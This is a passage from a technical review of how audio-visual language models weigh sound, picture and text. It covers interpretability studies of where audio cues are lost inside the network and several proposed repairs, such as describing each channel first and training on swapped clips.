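The models abstained too often when one original channel remained and too rarely when all three had been replaced, where no model abstained in more than 82% of cases. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% with three matching channels to 70.5% with two replaced, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Asking models to reason step by step brought most of them closer to the human pattern overall, but it made some answer more often when they should have abstained. With all three channels replaced, Gemini 2.0's abstention rate dropped from 81.4% to 50.8%.

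The human pattern needs careful interpretation because the annotators' judgements also defined the correct answers. When two channels are replaced, the three channels usually convey three different things, so comparing them doesn't identify the original. The answer options probably do, because often only one option fits anything in the clip. When all three channels are replaced, usually no option fits. The test may therefore measure whether a model checks the options against the clip as much as whether it notices that the channels disagree.

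It also found yet another order of preference, with text first, then video, then sound. Replacing the text lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22% of its original value, replacing the video by 7%, and replacing the sound by at most 1%. The models were right 36.4% of the time when only the sound was original, 68.7% when only the video was, and 79.6% when only the text was. People had recognised the subject about equally well from each channel alone, in 93% to 95% of cases, so the sounds were clear enough to use. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the written passages may still have been easier for the models.

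## Where cues are lost inside the network, and attempts to repair it

When a model ignores a clear sound, its encoder may have lost the sound, or the language model may have received it without using it in the answer. Researchers can check which happened by examining the vectors inside the language model. This requires models with public parameters, and most researchers have chosen small ones, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Most have also used sounds such as engines, animals and musical instruments, which are easier to label than a tone of voice. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about how models handle emotional voices.

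### Three ways of looking inside

The first method, the "logit lens", reads intermediate vectors as words. It applies the formula that turns a model's final vector into word scores, *z* = *W h* + *b*, to vectors from earlier layers or from positions that hold sound. If "siren" gets the highest score at a sound position, the network has represented the siren in a form close to language. If no sensible word appears, the network may still represent the sound in some other form.

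Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, tests whether a model uses what it has represented. In each layer, position *i* gives position *j* a share of its attention,

*a*_ij = e^(*s*_ij) / Σ_k e^(*s*_ik),

where *s*_ij is a score that the model calculates from the two positions' vectors. Setting *s*_ij to minus infinity makes the share zero, so *i* can no longer collect anything from *j*. Researchers usually block several neighbouring layers at once and see whether the answer changes.

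Blocking attention to the video also raises the shares given to text and sound, because the shares must still add up to 100%. Suppose a position gives 70% of its attention to text, 25% to video and 5% to sound. With the video blocked, text gets about 93% and sound about 6.7%, each a third more than before. If the model then describes the sound better, the cause could be the removal of a misleading picture or the extra weight on sound.

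The third method, information decomposition, estimates how much of an answer depends on video alone, sound alone, information available from either, and information available only from combining the two.

### Sounds missing from the captions

Selvakumar and colleagues used the first two methods, mainly on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard in 500 YouTube clips. Half of the clips kept their own sound, and the other half had a soundtrack that did not match the picture. A language model used written descriptions of the clips to score how well each caption covered the actual sounds. On 200 captions, its scores correlated at .82 with those of two people, who also worked from written descriptions.

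The captions included 60% of the audio content when sound and picture matched, but only 23% when they did not. The researchers used the logit lens on the sound positions and recovered 61.4% of the audio content. Two other models showed similar gaps on mismatched clips.

| Model | Audio content in captions | Audio content readable inside |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 23% | 61.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 22.1% | 75.4% |
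| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 34.1% | 59.9% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, and part of the gap between them comes from the scoring. A caption lost marks for inventing sounds, while the internal measure only checked whether words for the real sounds appeared somewhere. The drop from 60% to 23% doesn't have this problem, because the same rules applied to both sets of captions.

The readable words mostly named the source of a sound, such as "drill" or "horse". Words for actions appeared less consistently, and words for the character of a sound, such as "light music", were rare. Tone of voice is also part of a sound's character, so the logit lens might show less evidence of it.

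Next, the researchers asked the model only what it heard. They blocked attention from the generated words to either the sound or the video, nine layers at a time. In mismatched clips, blocking the sound in the last layers cut the audio score by up to half. Blocking the video in those layers raised the score by roughly half, close to the level for matched clips. Blocking the video also helped VideoLLaMA 2.1 a great deal and MiniCPM-o less. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that vision suppresses sound in the deep layers.

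They also looked for the origin of this preference by comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes in pictures but not sound. At each step, both models received the words written so far. For 66% of the words about sounds, Qwen2.5-VL's first choice was the word Qwen2.5-Omni had written, and that word was outside its top three for only 15%. One clip shows a helicopter flying over a city, while the soundtrack has a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", much as Qwen2.5-VL would have, but it also mentioned a child speaking, which Qwen2.5-VL did not predict.

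InternOmni gave a similar result, with 71% of words matching the first choice of InternVL, the model it extends. These percentages probably understate how much the sound contributed. Half of the clips had their own soundtrack, so the picture often indicated what the sound was. The words already written could also make the next one predictable. Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from training dominated by pictures, but competition between channels during joint training could have the same effect.

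### Integration in the middle layers

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied the same small version of Qwen2.5-Omni in *From Senses to Decisions* and concluded that the model combines sound and picture much earlier. They used four-option questions about people speaking, such as what a man says just before he puts on a jacket.

They too found strong attention to the video in late layers, with a sharp rise at layer 31 (the last is layer 35). But most of it went to a few positions, usually the first one in a frame. The vectors there had extremely large values in the same few dimensions as the vectors at certain positions in the system prompt. Such positions are called attention sinks because they attract attention whatever they contain. To check whether this late attention mattered, the researchers blocked it from layer 31 onwards.

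| Attention blocked in layers 31 to 35 | % correct |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24 |
| From the answer position to the video | 42.24 |
| From all text to the video | 42.31 |
| From all text to the video and sound | 42.52 |

The researchers then blocked seven layers at a time, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They measured the effect on the probability *p* of its answer as

Δ*p* = (*p*_blocked − *p*_normal) / *p*_normal,

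so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as −50%. Frames exchanged information with one another, and on some tasks with the sound, in the early and middle layers. In the middle layers, the words of the question then collected information from both. The answer position read it from the question in the late layers, and blocking its direct access to the sound or video made little difference.

If this account is right, the model should no longer need the sound and video once their information has passed into the question. The researchers deleted both after layer 26, and most of the question after layer 29. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four tasks about speakers and stayed at 66.67% on a separate set of questions about emotions in videos. Information took the same route in the seven-billion-parameter version of the model and in two sizes of video-SALMONN 2 Plus.

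### What would settle the disagreement

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The later study, by Suharitdamrong and colleagues, used only ordinary videos, in which the sound matches the picture. On such videos, Selvakumar and colleagues also found that blocking either channel lowered the audio score by only about 10%. They found the large effects on mismatched clips.

Attention sinks do not explain those effects either. Blocking late attention to the video improved the descriptions of sound, so that attention must have had some effect. But Selvakumar and colleagues' own results show that the amount of attention is a poor guide to its importance. Attention to the sound was close to zero after the first few layers, yet blocking it in the last layers cut the audio score by up to half.

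The task may also matter. A model writing a caption can consult the clip again for each word, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked different information paths inside four audio models, including Qwen3-Omni. Transcription suffered most when they blocked the path from the recording to the generated words. Question answering generally suffered more when they blocked the path from the recording to the prompt, or from the prompt to the answer. Captioning may resemble transcription in this respect, although these experiments did not involve video.

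*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about captions. It traces each word's score back to the positions the model read when producing it, without blocking any of them. In clips with swapped soundtracks, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's words for the event in the soundtrack got an average of 5.90 points from sound positions and none from video positions. Its words for the event on screen got 8.32 points from video and 0.19 from sound. Six of the nine models produced enough words about the soundtrack event to analyse, and in all six, those words drew more on sound than on video.

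This suggests that captions draw some information directly from the sound, rather than getting all of it through the question. But the method adds up contributions from all layers, so these figures do not show whether this happens in the later layers. Positions can also contain information from elsewhere, so a video position may already contain some information from the sound.

Cascone and colleagues also found that a model can compensate for a missing channel, so experiments that remove one can understate how much the model uses it. When they replaced the sound with silence, the sound positions contributed 0.66 points less to Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's words for sources of sound, such as "baby", but the video contributed 0.69 points more. The total score hardly changed, even though the model had been using the sound. Small effects of blocking in matched clips may hide the same kind of compensation.

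The decisive experiment would use one model and one set of matched and mismatched clips, and ask the model for both captions and multiple-choice answers. Researchers would then block the same late layers in every condition.

| If the late effect comes from | Blocking late attention to the video should |
|---|---|
| the task | change captions but not multiple-choice answers |
| conflict between channels | change both on mismatched clips and neither on matched ones |
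| attention sinks and redistributed attention | help no more than blocking the sinks alone |

A further control would replace the video's vectors with average ones while holding the attention shares fixed, so that the sound could not gain weight. The evidence for middle-layer integration is strong for multiple-choice questions about ordinary clips. For captions of conflicting clips, the picture more likely than not has some late influence. The emotion test described earlier also suggests late influence, because blocking misleading sound helped most in the last layers.

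### Information that only two channels together supply

Neither experiment measures how much an answer depends on combining sound and picture. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, tried to measure this directly. They call their method Sensory PID and split the information into four parts:

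*I*(*Y*; *V*, *A* | *T*) = *U*_video + *U*_audio + *R* + *S*.

*Y* is the model's answer, and *V*, *A* and *T* are the video, sound and text it received. The left side is how much the video and sound together reduce uncertainty about the answer once the text is known. *U*_video is the information that only the video supplies, and *U*_audio is the information that only the sound supplies. *R* is redundant information that either could supply, and *S* is synergy, the information available only from combining both.

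Suppose a colleague always says "Nice work", and the four cases below are equally common.

| Face | Voice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| smiling | warm | sincere |
| smiling | flat | sarcastic |
| blank | warm | sarcastic |
| blank | flat | sincere |

A viewer who sees only the smile has a 50% chance of judging correctly whether the speaker is sarcastic, and so does a listener who hears only the flat voice. Each channel alone provides no information about the sarcasm, but together they provide one bit, all of it synergy. If the face always revealed the sarcasm and the voice never did, the bit would be unique to the video. If each revealed it independently, the bit would be redundant.

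Real sarcasm is rarely so simple. Suppose instead that the colleague is sarcastic only when smiling with a flat voice. A blank face or a warm voice is enough to rule out sarcasm. Each channel alone supplies 0.31 bits, and the two together supply 0.81. The formula has four unknown parts and only three measured quantities, so the synergy could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits, depending on how much of the two channels' information counts as overlap.

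Fang and colleagues therefore use the BATCH estimator from *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023). It searches for a hypothetical version of the data in which each channel separately relates to the answer as it does in the real data, but the two together give as little information about the answer as possible. Synergy is the information the two channels give together in the real data beyond that minimum. In the second example it is 0.50 bits.

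People find these parts hard to judge. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023), raters mostly judged language to be the dominant channel in clips containing sarcasm or humour. The researchers attribute disagreement among the raters to different views about whether the sarcasm was in the words alone or appeared only when the words were combined with the video.

Fang and colleagues applied their method to questions about music videos. The table covers questions meant to require both sound and picture.

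| Model | Unique to video | Unique to sound | Redundant | Synergy | % correct | % correct without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the total. Swapping videos between clips also lowered accuracy much more than swapping soundtracks, which supports the finding that the models relied mainly on the picture.

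Synergy may be low because the models combine sound and picture poorly, or because many of the questions don't require combining them. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points, which fits either explanation. Scores from people watching the muted clips would help distinguish between the two.

Fang and colleagues' estimates also rely on averaging all of a clip's sound vectors into one and doing the same for the video, which removes most information about timing. Some questions depend on that timing, such as whether a visible cello is always playing. The estimates also show almost no redundancy, which is surprising for music videos, where seeing a cello and hearing one often support the same answer.

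Information unique to video rose first across the layers, and synergy appeared mainly in the later ones. This doesn't establish late integration, because the measure shows when joint information affects the answer, not where the model combined it. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also found that combined information passes from the question to the answer position late. With the same video and sound, late synergy was much lower for "Which instrument is being played?" than for "Is the violin playing the high pitch?"

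### Swapping sound and picture separately

In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) measure how much picture and sound each sway a model's answer, without removing either one. They take two real clips with different answers to the same question and make all four combinations of picture and sound. For each combination, they record the margin *m*, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margins below are invented examples for the question "Is there a cello sound?"

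| Picture | Sound | Margin for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| cello | cello | 2.0 |
| cello | trumpet | 0.2 |
| trumpet | cello | −0.2 |
| trumpet | trumpet | −2.0 |

If the first letter below stands for the picture and the second for the sound, the effects are

*E*_sound = ½ [(*m*_cc − *m*_ct) + (*m*_tc − *m*_tt)] = ½ (1.8 + 1.8) = 1.8,

*E*_picture = ½ [(*m*_cc − *m*_tc) + (*m*_ct − *m*_tt)] = ½ (2.2 + 2.2) = 2.2.

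The shortcut index is the picture's share of the total effect:

|*E*_picture| / (|*E*_sound| + |*E*_picture|) = 2.2 / 4.0 = 0.55.

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. In this example, the model answers "yes" when it sees a cello and hears a trumpet, so its answer follows the picture. Unlike a single swap, a full factorial design averages each effect over both versions of the other channel. The test also avoids silence and black frames, which can have odd effects. Cascone and colleagues found that silence made two versions of MiniCPM-o more likely, on average, to produce words about the missing sound.

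On 65 sets of questions about sound, the index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, so the picture influenced their answers roughly as much as the sound did. For questions about the picture, where the index should be 1, Qwen2.5-Omni reached 0.75. The relevant input had more influence on its answers here than it did for questions about sound, but irrelevant sound still affected them.

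The index is more useful for comparing models than for judging how close a single model is to perfect. Because it uses absolute values, small random effects in opposite directions do not cancel, so even a model with no consistent preference for the picture would score above zero.

### Describing each channel before answering

Back-patching, described earlier for audio models, alters vectors while the model runs. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler repair, Omni-Catalyst, in which the model first describes the sound or picture, then answers using both its description and the original clip. The method needs no training and raised accuracy by an average of 7.29 percentage points across seven models.

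| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, % correct | Direct answer | After describing |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds that the picture may falsely suggest | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Objects that the sound may falsely suggest | 66.8 | 82.0 |
| OmniBench (picture and sound) | 46.5 | 51.7 |
| WorldSense (video and sound) | 39.2 | 45.7 |

Asking the same model to reconsider its first answer raised its OmniBench score by only 1.5 points, so extra computation does not explain most of the gain from descriptions. Replacing the original clip with the descriptions made performance worse. Reference descriptions of the sound gave a larger gain than the model's own, about 13 points in one comparison, so the models' descriptions were incomplete or partly wrong.

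On OmniBench, this model's gains came mostly from speech, where accuracy rose from 39.6% to 52.5%. Music improved by 1.8 points and other sounds by 0.7. The speech gain may not reflect better social perception, because a description of speech can help just by recording the words. For example, it might report that "she says she is fine" but omit her flat voice. An and colleagues did not test separately whether the descriptions captured tone. Including tone might help, since adding the speaker's inferred state to the text made appropriate action more common in the earlier Hear2Act experiment.

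The improvement is more certain than the reason for it. An and colleagues compared each input vector with the vectors of the generated answer in the last layer, and used the highest cosine similarity to measure alignment. Sound and video vectors were less aligned with the answer than text vectors were, and received less attention. Describing the sound increased both its alignment and the attention it received. But attention and similarity in the last layer are weak evidence of how information reached the answer, because Suharitdamrong and colleagues found attention sinks there. An and colleagues leave the underlying cause open.

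### Giving some training examples more weight

Fang and colleagues used information decomposition to choose which examples a model should learn from most. So far they have tested this only on models that take in pictures and text, so it is not yet a repair for sound. For each example, they compare how uncertain the model is with the picture alone, with the text alone and with both. If *H* is uncertainty, the potential benefit of combining them is

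*F* = min(*H*_picture, *H*_text) − *H*_both, or zero if this is negative.

An example gets priority if *F* is high but the model currently shows little synergy and relies little on the text alone. The score is

(1 − synergy share) × (1 − text-only share) × *F*.

During further training, examples with the highest scores counted three times as much as usual, and those where the model relied most on the text counted half as much.

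Compared with ordinary training on the same 3,000 examples, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the reasoning test MMStar from 62.0 to 64.3 (95% interval for the gain, 1.4 to 3.2). Scores rose by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two other tests, and fell by 0.5 and 0.3 on two that depend more on knowledge. Estimated synergy rose from 1.20 to 1.36. The choice of examples mattered, since giving extra weight to random ones did not help.

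The method did not work for every model. Gemma 3 12B relied heavily on text before training, and its MMStar score was 1.9 points lower with the weighting than without it. Fang and colleagues suggest that the method can strengthen an existing tendency to combine channels but may not create one.

### Training on the swapped clips

Ma and Lin's repair, DMC-Repair, uses the same four combinations as their test. If the question is about sound, the correct answer fits the sound, whatever the picture shows. Each picture therefore appears equally often with "yes" and "no" and can't predict the answer. Questions about the picture are answered from the picture regardless of the sound, so the model has to learn from the question which channel to use. Some earlier post-training on social clips improved scores partly by teaching models which answers were common, and this balanced design makes that much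 less likely.

Ma and Lin started with a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that had further training in describing sound and picture separately. They trained it on 6,176 combinations made from music videos, then tested the repaired model on questions they had set aside.

| Result for questions about sound | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|
| Shortcut index, 128 new sets of music questions | 0.559 to 0.224 (down 59.9%) |
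| Answers that follow the sound in a conflict, same questions | up 13.7 points |
| Answers that follow the sound in a conflict, everyday videos | up 18 points |
| Accuracy on unaltered everyday videos | up 14 points |

The everyday videos came from a collection that Ma and Lin had not used for training, so the model had not just learned facts about instruments. The repair also halved the index in MiniCPM-o 2.6. The full effect required both the conflicts and the labels. When training left out one channel instead of contradicting it, or taught the model to report a mismatch, the index stayed about twice as high as after the full repair.

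Ma and Lin tried several versions of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours those that score well, but these did not produce the same change. Three kinds of reward from an AI judge increased the picture's influence on answers about sound. One judge rewarded descriptions of the picture about three times as often as descriptions of the sound. Ordinary rewards for correct answers also failed, because on natural clips a model can get the right answer from the wrong channel. But the index stayed low when reinforcement learning followed the repair.

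The repair also improved accuracy by 5.8 points on questions from the AVHBench test about sounds that the picture may falsely suggest. In Ma and Lin's results, most of this gain came from audible objects that the model had previously missed, so the model may not have become better at ignoring misleading pictures. Selvakumar and colleagues also point out that an audio-visual model scored 75.6% on such questions with the video and 73.0% without it, so the video did not mislead it overall.

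The method shows little sign so far of improving social perception. On IntentBench, which asks about people's intentions and emotions, the score rose only from 60.64% to 61.33%. Ma and Lin can also label a swapped clip automatically only if the question concerns one channel, which is a limitation for cases such as sarcasm. If the question concerns both, nobody knows the right answer for a face from one clip and a voice from another, so they trained on the two original clips alone. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.7% to 53.9%, which could be chance. To train a model on the colleague's "Nice work", researchers would need people to watch each new combination of face and voice and judge what it means.
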